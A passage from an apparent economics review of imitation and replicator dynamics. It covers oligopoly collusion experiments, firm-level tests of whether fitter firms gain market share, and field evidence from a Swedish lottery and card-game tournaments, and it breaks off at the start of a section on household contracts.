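Suppose firm 1 raises its output from 3 to 4, perhaps by mistake. Both firms now earn less, but firm 1 earns more than firm 2 because it sells more units at the same price. If firm 2 copies the more profitable firm, both produce 4 and earn 30. The same process can raise output to 5 and then to 6, the competitive output, where the price equals the cost of a unit. If firm 1 then cuts back to 5, its profit rises from 10 to 14.5, but firm 2 earns 15.5, so an imitator would not copy the cut.

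Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that if firms copy the most profitable firm and very rarely make mistakes, the industry spends almost all its time at the competitive output. The argument fits Schaffer's 1988 definition of evolutionary stability for small populations, which requires that a firm that departs from the common strategy earn less than the firms that keep to it. In *Imitation* (2007), Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler extended the result to many other imitation rules, including proportional imitation.

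Proportional imitation does not have this effect in the large populations for which it produces the replicator equation, because one consumer's switch of brand barely changes anyone else's payoff. Comparing two people's payoffs therefore shows which brand is better. In the duopoly, firm 1's extra unit lowers its own profit by 1.4 and its rival's by 8.6, so comparing their profits favors the firm that does more damage to the other.

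### What participants could see

Whether people imitate in such markets depends heavily on what they know. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, gave each group different information. Some participants copied successful rivals when they could see them, and their markets were more competitive. Others moved towards best replies. Overall, markets became less competitive when firms were told more about demand and costs, and more competitive when they were told more about rivals' outputs and profits.

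*Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly markets?* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2000) compared firms that saw every rival's action and profit with firms that saw only averages, and found that the firms with the detailed figures competed harder. According to Friedman and colleagues, copying the most profitable rival also describes behaviour well in experiments by Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans in 2002 and by Apesteguia and colleagues in 2007, where participants could observe rivals' outputs and profits. Most experiments of this type lasted about 50 rounds.

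Dixon, Sbriglia and Somma (2006), in *Learning to collude*, changed whom the firms could compare themselves with. In each of ten sessions, nine or ten students chose among six rules for setting output, such as always producing the equilibrium quantity or always matching the rival. Each student's rule was then matched against every other student's rule in a two-firm market. At the end of each "day" a student learned her own profit and the average profit of all students, but nothing about any particular rival. In some sessions she could pay a fee to see the rule and profit of one other student chosen at random.

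Firms in these markets tended towards collusion, holding output down and sharing a higher profit. Full collusion would have given an average profit of 648 a day, and the Nash equilibrium with equal outputs would have given 576. Over the last ten days, average profit ranged from 565 to 641 across the ten sessions and was at least 600 in eight of them. Dixon and colleagues found that students tended to change their rule when they earned less than the average, which resembles the dissatisfaction protocol.

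This leads away from the competitive output because firms compare themselves with the whole industry. If most pairs in the duopoly above produce 3 each and earn 40, a pair producing 4 and 3 earns 38.6 and 31.4. Both firms earn less than the average, so both have a reason to change, whereas a firm that looked only at its rival would consider the output of 4 a success. However, the design somewhat favored collusion. If two firms always match each other, their output is undetermined, and the experimenters awarded such pairs the full collusive profit.

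### From copying to collusion

Friedman and colleagues suspected that 50 rounds were too few to show how imitators behave in the long run. They shortened each round to four seconds, fitting 1,200 rounds into under two hours. The 72 participants played in groups of two or three and changed partners every 400 rounds. After each round, participants saw every firm's output and profit. They did not know the formulas for price and profit, only that the rules were the same for everyone and never changed.

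| Rounds | Median output, two firms | Median profit, two firms | Median output, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 4.54 | 23.7 | 3.46 |
| 1–400 | 3.17 | 35.5 | 3.11 |
| 401–800 | 0.57 | 63.1 | 2.74 |
| 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 68.5 | 2.08 |

The competitive output per firm is 6 with two firms and 4 with three, and the Nash equilibrium output is 3 with two firms and 2.67 with three. Two firms earn the most together, 69 each, if both produce 0.1, the smallest amount allowed. In the first 50 rounds, groups of both sizes produced between the equilibrium and competitive levels, as in earlier experiments. Output then fell below the equilibrium level, and by the last 400 rounds the median pair was close to perfect collusion.

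Friedman and colleagues estimated how participants adjusted their output from one round to the next. In the first 50 rounds, participants in pairs closed about 59% of the gap to the highest output each round, which in this market belongs to the most profitable firm. In the last 50 rounds they closed 10%, too small to distinguish from zero. They had instead begun to move towards their rival's output, whether it was higher or lower, closing 32% of that gap each round. In groups of three, the share of the gap to the highest output that participants closed fell from 66% to zero, and the share of the gap to their rivals' average rose from zero to 56%. Throughout, participants also tended to keep changing output in the same direction if their last change had raised their profit, and to reverse direction if it had lowered it.

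Matching combined with trial and error leads to collusion. If both firms cut their output from 3 to 2, each one's profit rises from 40 to 50, so both keep cutting. If only one cuts, it earns 38 and its rival 52, but a rival that matches will soon cut too. Matching also punishes a firm that raises its output, since the rival raises its own a few seconds later. When Friedman and colleagues simulated firms that used the estimated mixture of rules with some random choices, the simulated median outputs were close to the real ones, at 4.3 for the early rounds and 0.37 for the last 400.

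The participants did not reach this outcome by working out how the market worked. At the end of some sessions, Friedman and colleagues paid them for correct answers to questions about it. One question was whether a firm earns more by producing 3 or 6 when its rival produces 3. All twelve participants who answered it chose 6, although 6 earns 30 and 3 earns 40.

Participants showed some foresight. Collusion collapsed in the last few rounds before they changed partners, when a rival would have no time to retaliate. People who reacted only to past profits would have no reason to behave differently near the end. Friedman and colleagues also point to improvement over the session. In pairs, the average spell of collusion grew from 24 rounds in the first block of 400 rounds to 174 in the third, and the time pairs needed to return to collusion after a defection fell from 68 rounds to 14. This is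 weaker evidence of foresight, since people who had only become quicker at matching would show the same improvement.

Collusion of this kind seems to require a market with very few firms. In a 2016 replication by Oechssler and co-authors, summarised in FORRT's replication catalogue under *From imitation to collusion*, pairs of firms behaved like those in the original experiment, but no market with four firms became permanently collusive.

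The number of repetitions also matters. The first 50 rounds took about three minutes, compared with more than an hour in older experiments, yet the results were much the same. Experiencing the outcomes of earlier rounds apparently mattered more than having time to think. A company that sets its capacity once a year would take a century to complete 100 rounds, although its managers know far more about demand and costs than these participants did.

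### Tests of anticipation

People's behaviour just before they change partners shows that they can foresee a rival's reaction. It is harder to detect whether they forecast where a whole population is heading. In 2001 Tang tested Selten's theory of anticipatory learning, in which people respond to the other side's next adjustment, in laboratory games with three strategies on each side. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) report in *Testing the TASP* that Tang compared games with stable and unstable equilibria and found no strong difference in behaviour. A later study by Engle-Warnick and Hopkins, in which the same two people played each other repeatedly, found no strong difference either.

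Cason and colleagues designed a test in which the difference should be easier to see. They added a fourth strategy, "Dumb", to rock-paper-scissors. It pays 90 against each of the others and 0 against itself. They used two versions of the game, and in both the only Nash equilibrium has half the population playing Dumb. In the first, a draw among rock, paper and scissors pays 90 and a win pays 120. Belief learners who give recent rounds more weight should move away from the equilibrium and cycle among these three strategies without playing Dumb. In the second, a draw pays 60 and a win pays 150, and the same learners should approach the equilibrium.

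Because people make errors, Cason and colleagues also varied the money at stake, paying some groups two and a half times as much for the same points. If higher stakes reduce errors, theories of equilibrium with errors predict that more people will play Dumb in both games, because its equilibrium share is a half. Belief learning predicts that fewer people will play it in the unstable game, because more accurate choices widen the cycle. Dumb was less common in the unstable game with high stakes than in the other three treatments, though many people still played it.

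The result supports belief learning over equilibrium, but belief learners base their forecasts on what others have been doing, and their responses keep the unstable cycle going. There was no sign in the experiment that participants noticed the cycle and anticipated its next step.

The clearer evidence of foresight comes from settings where people can influence one another. Bouchez and Friedman report that players in groups of fewer than six were much more willing to give up current payoff to raise the group's earnings, and perhaps their own later earnings. Some cooperated in a prisoners' dilemma, especially in groups of two or four, but cooperation was much rarer when every group had more than six members.

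Groups also sometimes reached the more profitable of two equilibria in games like the choice between a shared and a stand-alone ordering system, although the replicator equation leads to the safer one from more starting points. Larger gains from cooperation could move groups towards the more profitable equilibrium. Bouchez and Friedman suggest that the theory may need to include "forward-looking attempts to influence others' behavior". Matsui and Matsuyama's agents look ahead but cannot influence anyone.

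### Replicator paths without imitators

A group can follow the replicator path even when few of its members imitate. Suppose twelve people play hawk-dove against each other, and hawks earn more than doves whenever fewer than two thirds of a player's opponents are hawks. Four people always play hawk, two always play dove, and the other six choose the best reply to the current shares when they get a chance to change. If the group starts with six hawks, two of the flexible doves switch, one after the other, and then nobody wants to change. The hawk share rises from a half to two thirds, as the replicator equation predicts, although nobody imitates and half the group never revises.

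Bouchez and Friedman found that in hawk-dove games some players consistently chose hawk and others consistently chose dove. The mixture of strategies therefore came from lasting differences between people, not from individuals switching between the two in the equilibrium proportions.

The equation predicts the hawk share in that group well enough, but it can mislead when someone changes what people can see. Evidence from Huck and colleagues suggests that if a regulator began to publish each firm's output and profit, imitators would become more common and competition fiercer in a small industry, at least for the first 50 rounds or so. An equation fitted to earlier market shares would not predict this, because those shares would not show how many firms would copy others if they could see their results.

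## Records of firms: do the fitter gain market share?

In most tests on company records, fitter firms gain market share slowly or hardly at all. A firm's "fitness" is whatever lets it expand, and economists usually measure it by unit cost, productivity or profit. The records cover thousands of firms over several years, so they can show whether whole industries change as the replicator equation predicts. Most tests use the version of the equation that Metcalfe published in 1994, in which a firm's share is its fraction of total sales.

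### A market that selects on cost

Hölzl (2012), in *Mobility Barriers and the Speed of Market Selection*, sets out the two rules behind Metcalfe's model. A firm's capacity grows at a rate f times its profit per unit, which is its price minus its unit cost. Customers drift towards cheaper sellers, so a firm's sales grow at the market's rate plus δ times the gap between the average price and its own price. Each firm sets the price at which its capacity and its sales grow equally fast:

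f(pᵢ − cᵢ) = g + δ(p̄ − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the firm's price, cᵢ its unit cost, p̄ the average price and g the growth rate of the market. Solving for the price, and then subtracting the market's growth from the firm's growth, gives the equation for its share sᵢ:

dsᵢ/dt = λsᵢ(c̄ − cᵢ), where λ = fδ/(f + δ)

This is the replicator equation with low cost as the payoff. The average cost c̄ weights each firm by its sales, and λ is the speed of selection.

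In a hypothetical market of constant size, three coffee roasters have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and unit costs of 10, 8 and 6. If f and δ are both 0.1, the speed is 0.05. The average cost, weighted by market share, is 8.6.

| Roaster | Share | Unit cost | Price | Profit per unit | Growth per period | Share after one period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 10 | 9.3 | −0.7 | −7% | 0.465 |
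| B | 0.30 | 8 | 8.3 | +0.3 | +3% | 0.309 |
| C | 0.20 | 6 | 7.3 | +1.3 | +13% | 0.226 |

Roaster C's cost is 2.6 below the average. It gives half of that advantage to its customers as a lower price and keeps the other half as profit. It needs the profit to build capacity and the low price to attract enough customers to use that capacity.

Metcalfe's central result is Fisher's principle applied to costs. The average cost changes only because sales move between firms:

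dc̄/dt = Σ cᵢ dsᵢ/dt = λ Σ sᵢcᵢ(c̄ − cᵢ) = λ(c̄² − Σ sᵢcᵢ²) = −λ × variance of costs

The variance is 0.5 × 1.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² + 0.2 × 2.6² = 2.44, so the average cost falls by 0.05 × 2.44 = 0.122 per period, although no roaster has cut its own cost. If all the roasters had the same cost, the average would not fall. After 20 periods roaster C has 80% of the market, the average cost is 6.47, and it is falling by only 0.05 per period. Selection gradually removes the cost differences that drive it, so further progress eventually requires innovation.

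Firms in this model invest a fixed fraction of their present profit and customers compare present prices, so neither looks ahead. Hölzl calls the fixed investment rule a limitation and suggests adding forward-looking behaviour.

### Selection compared with learning

Real firms also cut their own costs. If roaster A lowers its cost from 10 to 9.5 during the same period, the average falls by about 0.35. Of this, 0.25 comes from A's own improvement, which economists call the within-firm component. Another 0.122 comes from the movement of sales between firms. Economists call this the between-firm component and treat it as a measure of selection. The remainder, −0.0175, arises because A lost share while it improved. Selection accounts for about a third of the fall here.

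In real industries, selection usually contributes less to productivity growth than learning within firms does. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2013) found this in manufacturing in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. According to *Market Selection in Global Value Chains* (Mundt, Cantner and colleagues, 2021), the movement of sales explains less than 10% of productivity growth in that study. Hölzl reports that in Austrian manufacturing between 2002 and 2007, improvement within firms supplied 63.7% of productivity growth, and movement between firms in the same industry supplied 20.5%.

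*Replicator dynamics in value chains* (Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini, 2019) reviews work on German manufacturing from 1981 to 1998. Cantner and Krüger found a weak tendency for firms with above-average productivity to gain market share. The tendency was stronger after 1990, perhaps because reunification increased competition. A follow-up by Krüger did not confirm the finding. In British data, Disney and colleagues found a negative between-firm component, meaning that the less productive firms gained share.

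### Do fitter firms grow faster?

Other researchers test the equation directly by comparing each firm's growth with its fitness. Metcalfe himself did this with Calderini in 2000 for the Italian steel industry and found no convincing sign of replicator dynamics. Later studies had far more data. *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"* (Coad, 2007) follows 9,721 French manufacturers and measures fitness by profit. *Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010) uses both profit and productivity for French and Italian manufacturers with at least 20 employees.

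The previous two studies concern established firms. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'*, followed American firms of all kinds from their founding in 2004. Cantner, Krüger and Söllner (2010), in *Product Quality, Product Price, and Share Dynamics in the German Compact Car Market*, tracked individual products rather than firms.

The last column of the table gives the percentage of the variation in growth that goes with fitness, where the study estimated it.

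| Study | Sample | Years | Measure of fitness | Relation to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coad | 9,721 French manufacturers | 1996–2002 | Past profit | Small and positive for sales and employment, negative for value added |
| Bottazzi and colleagues | French and Italian manufacturers | 1989–2004 (France), 1991–2004 (Italy) | Value added per worker; operating profit as a fraction of sales | 3–5% |
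| Dosi, Moschella and colleagues | Manufacturers in four countries | 2001–2007 | Productivity relative to the industry | 14–19% |
| Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri | 863 new US firms | 2004–2011 | Value added per worker; profit as a fraction of sales | 19–21% for productivity, 1.4% for profit |
| Cantner, Krüger and Söllner | 635 compact car models in Germany | 2001–2006 | Quality for the price | None after one year; 11–13% after two to four years, including brand and year effects |

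Almost all of the 19–21% comes from changes in productivity. The replicator equation concerns levels, so a firm that stays 10% more productive than its rivals should keep gaining share. Among the new American firms, the estimates imply that such a firm's sales grow about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than otherwise. If its advantage has just risen from zero to 10%, its sales grow about 3.9 points faster in that year. Levels of productivity account for roughly 0.1% of the variation in growth. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues also found that changes matter more than levels in their four countries.

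The link between changes in productivity and growth is hard to interpret because sales enter both measures. Suppose a roaster has ten workers, sales of 1,000,000 and purchased inputs of 400,000. Its value added, which is sales minus inputs, is 60,000 per worker. If a large café chain becomes a customer and sales and inputs rise by 10% with the same staff, value added per worker rises to 66,000. The firm's records then show 10% growth in both productivity and sales, although the new customer caused both. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri state that they report associations and do not try to identify causes.

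There is also an economic reason why changes in productivity might matter more than its level. In the models that *Theories of market selection* (Fontanelli, 2023) groups as "rational equilibrium" theories, productivity determines a firm's size. A more productive firm is bigger than its rivals, but it grows only when its productivity rises. In the replicator equation, productivity instead determines how fast a firm grows. The records fit the equilibrium theories better on this point, but they don't prove those theories right, because sales and productivity are arithmetically linked.

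Firms can also lose market share by closing. Among the new American firms that closed, 53% were in the bottom two fifths for productivity in their final year and 29% were in the top two fifths. If closure were unrelated to productivity, each figure would be about 40%. More productive firms therefore survive more often, but productivity explains only a modest part of which firms survive, and profitability has no significant effect. About 93% of firms in the least productive fifth were still open a year later.

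The strength of selection varies with the industry. Among the new firms, productivity accounts for about 11% of the variation in growth in high-technology industries and 20% elsewhere. It accounts for about 17% in industries dominated by a few large firms and 20% in less concentrated ones. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri suggest that an innovation may take years to raise sales in technology firms, so current efficiency is a poor guide to success. Their one-year comparisons would not detect selection this slow.

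### Cars that give more for the money

The clearest support for the equation comes from the study of cars. Most firms sell several products in several markets, so an industry's average can hide strong competition within each market. Cantner, Krüger and Söllner avoided this problem by looking at one class of car in one country. They argue that buyers choose cars, and that firms gain or lose share through their products.

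Their measure of fitness is a car's value for money. It relates engine power, distance per litre of fuel, luggage space and outside dimensions (a proxy for safety) to the list price. A statistical procedure repeatedly compares each car model with random samples of the others and derives the weights from the data, so the researchers did not have to decide how many litres of luggage space are worth one kilowatt of engine power.

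They then compared a model's fitness in one year with the change in its market share over the following years. They found no clear relation after one year, but after two, three and four years, models that offered more for the price had gained share. Taken literally, the three-year estimate means that a model with fitness 5% above the market average increases its share by about half. The equation explains only part of the changes. Opel and Renault models lost share and Toyota models tended to gain it for reasons that the fitness measure does not capture.

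The replicator equation multiplies a model's advantage by its share, and so do the main tests. When Cantner, Krüger and Söllner used the fitness measure without multiplying it by share, the effect stayed positive but was never statistically significant. The finding therefore probably depends heavily on the best-selling models. The list prices leave out the discounts that many buyers received, so a model that looked like poor value may have gained share because dealers were selling it cheaply.

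A delay of two years or more is consistent with buyers learning from other owners, but also with slow changes in reputation or advertising, and the sales figures do not record how buyers chose their cars.

### Weak suppliers with strong customers

One explanation for the poor results elsewhere is that firms compete as parts of supply chains. Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini modelled chains in which each firm buys from one supplier and sells to one customer. The firms that sell to consumers compete on total cost, and each supplier's sales follow those of its customer.

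A small example shows how this can hide selection. Two chains start with equal market shares. In chain 1, a farm grows coffee at a cost of 5 and a roaster adds 3, for a total of 8. In chain 2, the farm's cost is 3 and the roaster adds 7, for a total of 10. With a speed of 0.05, chain 1 gains 2.5 percentage points of the market in the first period. The average total cost falls by 0.05, as the variance result requires, but the average cost of growing coffee rises by 0.05 because the higher-cost farm sells through the lower-cost roaster. A researcher who looked only at farms would conclude that the market favors less efficient farms.

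In the simulations, such reversals occurred when strong firms had weak partners, and selection among suppliers returned when firms could change partners. The simulations used no company data, so they show only that value chains could produce weak results.

Mundt and colleagues tested the idea with records of trade between 56 sectors in 43 countries from 2000 to 2014. For each sector in each country, such as Spanish pharmaceuticals, they calculated output per hour both for the sector alone and for every supplier, at home and abroad, that contributes to its final product. A typical sector's own productivity explains 12% of the variation in its growth, while the productivity of its whole supply chain explains 18%.

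The improvement is modest, and changes in productivity again matter about twice as much as levels, so accounting for value chains does not remove the main conflict with the equation. The units are also national industries, not individual firms. When the Chinese textile industry gains share in the world market, new firms, government policy and migration to the cities may all have contributed. A test on individual firms would need data on who supplies whom, and Mundt and colleagues could not obtain suitable data.

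### Firms that do not shrink

Hölzl argues that inefficient firms often have good reason to stay in the market because some of their costs are sunk, meaning that closing would not recover them. For example, a roaster cannot recover the money it spent on an oven that nobody will buy second-hand. If its unit cost is 10 and 4 of that pays for the oven, the roaster does better to keep producing than to close at any price above 6. Without sunk costs, it would have to leave once the price fell below 10. Hölzl cites a study by Asplund that estimates sunk costs at 50% to 80% of the cost of metalworking machinery. While the high-cost roaster keeps its customers, lower-cost roasters grow more slowly, so the average cost falls more slowly.

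The theory predicts that industries with high barriers have more firms that barely grow or shrink. In 38 Austrian industries between 2002 and 2005, about 15% of firms kept their average yearly change in employment within 5%. The predicted share is 12.5% for industries whose use of capital is one standard deviation below the mean and 18.7% for those one standard deviation above it. Industries in which workers change jobs often have fewer such stable firms, and Hölzl assumes that staff know-how is a smaller barrier there.

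Firm size can affect the result of this test. A firm that grows from 10 to 12 employees in three years exceeds the 5% annual limit, while a firm of 100 can add 15 people and stay within it. Industries with larger firms, which are common where production needs a lot of capital, may therefore appear more stable because of this arithmetic.

A second test avoids the problem by looking at productivity growth in 21 manufacturing industries. In industries where the measure of capital use is 0.1 higher, a little less than one standard deviation, the part of productivity growth that comes from sales moving between firms is about ten percentage points smaller. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few industries, but it has the sign the theory predicts.

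Barriers can explain why selection is slow, but Hölzl concedes that they cannot explain why less productive firms gain share in some industries. They also don't explain why a steady advantage has so little effect, since a low-cost firm should still gain share, only more slowly.

### Several qualities at once

A quality that helps a firm in one market may hurt it in another. In *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*, Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016) point out that a growing firm may have to offer higher wages to attract staff, which raises its unit cost. The firm with the lowest cost may therefore not grow fastest.

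Their method extends the variance result. With a single trait, the average changes at a rate equal to the variance of the trait multiplied by its effect on growth. With two traits it becomes

change in average of trait 1 = (effect of trait 1 × variance of trait 1) + (effect of trait 2 × covariance of the two traits)

The covariance measures how far the traits vary together. In one illustration, firms grow faster if their wage costs are low and if they can easily change their workforce. Changing staff often adds retraining costs, so adaptable firms tend to have higher costs. Selection for low wage costs lowers the average cost, but selection for adaptability raises it, so the average may not change at all.

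Holm and colleagues simulated 100 firms whose growth falls with the first of three traits and rises with the other two. When the traits were unrelated, the average of the first trait fell as expected. In one run where the first two traits had a correlation of 0.95, each unit of the first trait lowered relative growth by 0.51, yet its average rose by 0.08. The direct effect contributed −0.53 to this rise, the correlation with the second trait contributed +0.50, and a chance correlation with the third accounted for the rest. A researcher who compared growth with the first trait alone would have found a slope of about +0.08 and concluded that the trait hardly mattered.

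So a weak relation between productivity and growth could hide a strong one. Records of firms give this explanation some indirect support. The brand effects in the car study point to qualities beyond those measured, and in the French and Italian data, lasting differences between firms, whatever their source, account for much more of the variation in growth than productivity or profit does. But Holm and colleagues did not apply their method to real firms, and unless a researcher names the other traits in advance and measures them, any weak result can be attributed to something unobserved.

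### Productivity is not profit

In Metcalfe's model profit pays for growth, but most tests measure productivity, which is at best a rough substitute for profit. A firm that uses expensive machines has high value added per worker, even if the cost of the machines cancels the gain. An efficient firm may also choose low prices. Bottazzi and colleagues cite work by Foster and co-authors, who separated physical output per unit of input from a firm's margin and found that the two seem to move in opposite directions.

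Tests that use profit itself do worse, which suggests that poor measurement is not the whole problem. Profit explains about 1.4% of the variation in growth among the new American firms, and 3–5% among French and Italian manufacturers. In Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri's survey of earlier studies, some found that profit had a positive effect on growth, some a negative effect and some no effect. Among young firms alone, profit was associated with faster growth in Sweden, slower growth in South Korea and neither in Spain.

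Profit is also hard to measure. Many of the new American firms had no employees at first, so part of their recorded profit may be the owner's pay. That is less likely to matter for the large French and Italian firms, where the link is also weak.

Bottazzi and colleagues found that more productive firms earn higher profits and that the differences last for years, but that the more profitable firms do not grow faster than their rivals. This contradicts the model's investment rule, under which every firm spends the same fraction of its unit profit on expansion.

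### What a sales record leaves out

Even a strong link between fitness and growth would not show what caused the growth. A firm can reach the same sales figures by reinvesting profit, copying a rival's method, or building a plant years ahead of expected demand.

Copying can make selection look absent even when the replicator equation holds perfectly. Suppose there are 100 roasters of equal size, and 20 have an oven that lowers unit cost from 10 to 8. The others gradually copy it, so the average cost falls from 9.6 to 8 while every roaster keeps 1% of the market. The equation may describe the spread of the oven exactly, if the share is the fraction of firms using it. But a decomposition of productivity would attribute the entire improvement to learning within firms and none to selection. The weak results therefore count against the equation for sales but provide little evidence about the equation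 for strategies, because the records do not list which methods each firm used or when it adopted them.

Hölzl points out that firms afraid of losing profit may improve their management or products before they lose any customers. Competition then raises productivity without changing market shares.

Planning ahead is just as hard to detect. Coad found that growth has a strong effect on later profit, while profit has only a small effect on later growth. *Disentangling the firm growth process*, a study of French manufacturers from 1996 to 2004, likewise found that employment growth leads to sales growth, which has a large effect on the growth of profits. Firms that waited for profit before expanding would show the reverse order. A chain that borrows to open shops in a new suburb before the residents arrive would fit the observed pattern, but so would a chain that had a lucky year and spread its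 rent over more customers. Coad attributes the pattern to growth itself making firms more profitable, which requires no forecast.

Models in which firms look ahead can also produce records that look like selection. Fontanelli describes a model by Jovanovic in which firms learn how productive they are from their results and decide whether to continue based on expected future profits. Efficient firms grow and inefficient ones shrink and leave, as in Metcalfe's market, although here firms plan their exits. To tell the two models apart, a researcher would need to know what managers expected when they invested, but company accounts record only what they spent.

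## Evidence from consumers outside the laboratory

Few field studies of consumers set out to test the replicator equation, and only two of the studies in this section use it. Researchers studying a Swedish lottery derived a form of the equation from a rule for imitating winners, and others used it to predict which decks would spread among trading-card players. The studies of electricity contracts, health insurance and cigarettes had other purposes, but their data show how often consumers reconsider their choices and whether they look ahead.

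In *Learning by Imitation in Games*, Mohlin, Östling and Wang (2014) explain that imitation is hard to tell apart from other ways of learning, so most evidence for it in games comes from the laboratory. A good field test needs a game with fixed rules that many people play repeatedly and cannot solve by reasoning. A lottery that began in Sweden in January 2007 came close to meeting these conditions.

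### The lowest number nobody else picks

In Limbo, a daily game run by the Swedish state-owned company Svenska Spel, players chose whole numbers from 1 to 99,999. The lowest number chosen exactly once won the main prize of at least 100,000 kronor. Each bet cost 10 kronor, about one euro, and a player could place up to six a day. *Learning by Similarity-weighted Imitation in Winner-takes-all Games* (Mohlin, Östling and Wang, 2018) analyses the game's first 49 days. Players placed an average of 53,783 bets a day in total, so at least about 9,000 people took part on a typical day.

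A low number is good only if other players avoid it. In the Nash equilibrium, bets are spread so that a bet on any number has the same small chance of winning. Hardly anyone could have calculated this spread, but the bets moved towards it.

| Week | Average number chosen | Median number chosen | Average winning number | Overlap with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,512 | 1,203 | 1,159 | 45% |
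| 2 | 2,963 | 1,552 | 1,906 | 59% |
| 3 | 2,479 | 1,669 | 2,212 | 65% |
| 4 | 2,294 | 1,604 | 1,818 | 65% |
| 5 | 2,396 | 1,699 | 2,720 | 68% |
| 6 | 2,718 | 2,057 | 2,867 | 73% |
| 7 | 2,484 | 1,936 | 1,982 | 73% |
| Equilibrium | 2,595 | 2,542 | 2,595 | about 87% |

The overlap, the percentage of bets that match the equilibrium distribution, would be only about 87% even if everyone played the equilibrium, because individual choices are random. In the first week, too many players chose very low numbers and a few chose very high ones. Later, more chose numbers between 2,000 and 5,000. Play had still not quite reached equilibrium in the seventh week.

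Players' bets tended to follow the winning numbers. When the winning number rose from one day to the next, the average bet usually rose the day after. A television programme announced the winning number every evening, but anyone who wanted the full list of bets had to download raw text files.

Mohlin and colleagues modelled this as follows.

1. Each number starts with a score equal to its share of the first day's bets.
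2. After each draw, one point goes to the winning number and its neighbours. The winner gets the most, and the amount falls steadily to zero 1,999 numbers away.
3. Players choose each number with a probability proportional to its score.

The sum of squared differences between the predicted and actual shares of bets was 0.0044 for imitation, 0.0107 for the equilibrium, and 0.0075 for a form of belief learning in which players use the full record of past bets to estimate which numbers are likely to win. The belief-learning model predicts that players move to higher numbers faster, and choose very low numbers less often, than they actually did. It also requires players to have the raw files and do a difficult calculation. In a laboratory version of the game, participants learned only the winning number and their own payoff, but still came close to equilibrium within about seven rounds.

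Reinforcement learning is far too slow to explain how players changed their bets. Someone who placed six bets a day for 49 days had about a 0.5% chance of ever winning the main prize, so most players would have had no success to repeat.

The evidence for imitation has two weaknesses. Mohlin and colleagues designed their rule after seeing the lottery data. They also had no records of individual players, and differences between players may make imitation look better than it is. To address the first problem, they tested the rule on three new games in a laboratory in Taipei. In the first five rounds, its misfit was 29% to 41% lower than reinforcement learning's, even though they let the reinforcement learners also favour numbers close to their own past winning numbers.

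### How copying winners leads to the equation

The link to the replicator equation is simplest if only the exact winning number gains a point. Let pₖ be the share of bets on number *k*, πₖ the chance that a bet on it wins, and n the number of bets. Number *k* then wins with probability npₖπₖ. On day t the scores add up to t, and the draw adds one point, so the expected change in the share is

(npₖπₖ − pₖ)/(t + 1) = npₖ(πₖ − π̄)/(t + 1).

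The two sides are equal because one bet in n wins, so the average payoff π̄ is 1/n. This is the replicator equation multiplied by the number of bets, with steps that shrink as experience accumulates. A number gains share if its chance of winning exceeds its share of the bets. If a number attracts 0.01% of bets and has a 0.03% chance of winning on day 10, its share rises on average by 0.02/11, or about 0.002 percentage points.

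The factor n appears because everybody learns from the same winner. People who learned only from their own wins, or from one other player chosen at random, would follow the equation without n and change strategy tens of thousands of times more slowly. Public results can therefore make imitation fast in a market where people learn almost nothing from their own experience.

The rule that fits the lottery also rewards numbers close to the winning one, and with that feature it does not lead to the replicator equation in this game. In the laboratory version, removing the reward for nearby numbers raised the misfit over 20 rounds from 4.08 to 12.99, compared with 4.37 for the equilibrium. Players who copied only the exact winning numbers would crowd onto a few numbers, and a number chosen by several players cannot win. Simulations of the rule that includes nearby numbers end near the Nash equilibrium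 but not exactly at it. The lottery is therefore good evidence that people copy success, but the replicator equation only approximates how they did so.

The betting data that Mohlin and colleagues studied also provide little evidence about which kind of copying people would use in an ordinary market. Apart from some small consolation prizes, only one bet a day earned anything, so copying the top earner, copying everyone in proportion to payoff, and taking into account how many people chose each option all predict the same choices. When many people earn different amounts, these rules make different predictions, and of the versions that Mohlin and colleagues considered, only the one that weights each option by both its payoff and its number of users leads to the replicator equation.

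Lottery players probably lost little by not looking ahead. A bet did not commit a player beyond that draw, and a player who expected others to crowd around the previous day's winning number would still have faced tens of thousands of other bets. Mohlin and colleagues consider imitators in this game very hard to exploit in practice. Some laboratory participants, however, seemed to avoid the exact winning number while choosing numbers close to it, perhaps because they expected others to copy it.

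### Copying winning decks

The players in *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* also see public results. The study uses data from Pokémon tournaments with at least 50 players, held between 29 January and 19 February 2026. The 14 deck types it covers made up 69.5% of the decks players brought. Because a tie counts as a third of a win, the average win rate is about 48%, and the replicator equation predicts that decks with a higher win rate will become more common.

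| Deck | Share of players | Win rate | Predicted change | Trend one day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragapult Dusknoir | 15.5% | 46.7% | Down | Not reported |
| Grimmsnarl Froslass | 5.1% | 52.7% | Up | Down |
| Mega Absol Box | 5.0% | 51.7% | Up | Up |
| Gardevoir | 4.6% | 49.9% | Up | Up |
| Alakazam Dudunsparce | 2.8% | 44.7% | Down | Not reported |

The only check against later data came one day after the period ended and covered three decks. Two of the three predictions were right, but tossing a coin for each deck would do at least as well half the time. The wrong prediction was for the deck with the highest win rate.

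The paper attributes Grimmsnarl's fall to the growing popularity of Mega Absol, which usually beats it. Replicator dynamics allows for this, since payoffs change with shares, but the effect looks too small. Mega Absol had about 7% of the players who used the 14 decks. At the study's win rates, it would need about 31% to bring Grimmsnarl's win rate down to the average, if the other decks kept their relative shares. A change that large in one day is unlikely, so Grimmsnarl probably fell for some other reason.

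The study also assumes that players copied recent winners, but it has no record of whether they did, and the most popular deck, Dragapult, had a below-average win rate. Players may choose Dragapult because they know it well or already own the cards. Its win rate may also be low because less experienced players choose it, but their inexperience would have to lower the rate by at least 3.4 points in every pairing for the deck to otherwise win half its games. A better test would follow the shares of all 14 decks for several weeks and compare the predictions with a forecast of no change.

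### Households that stay on worse contracts

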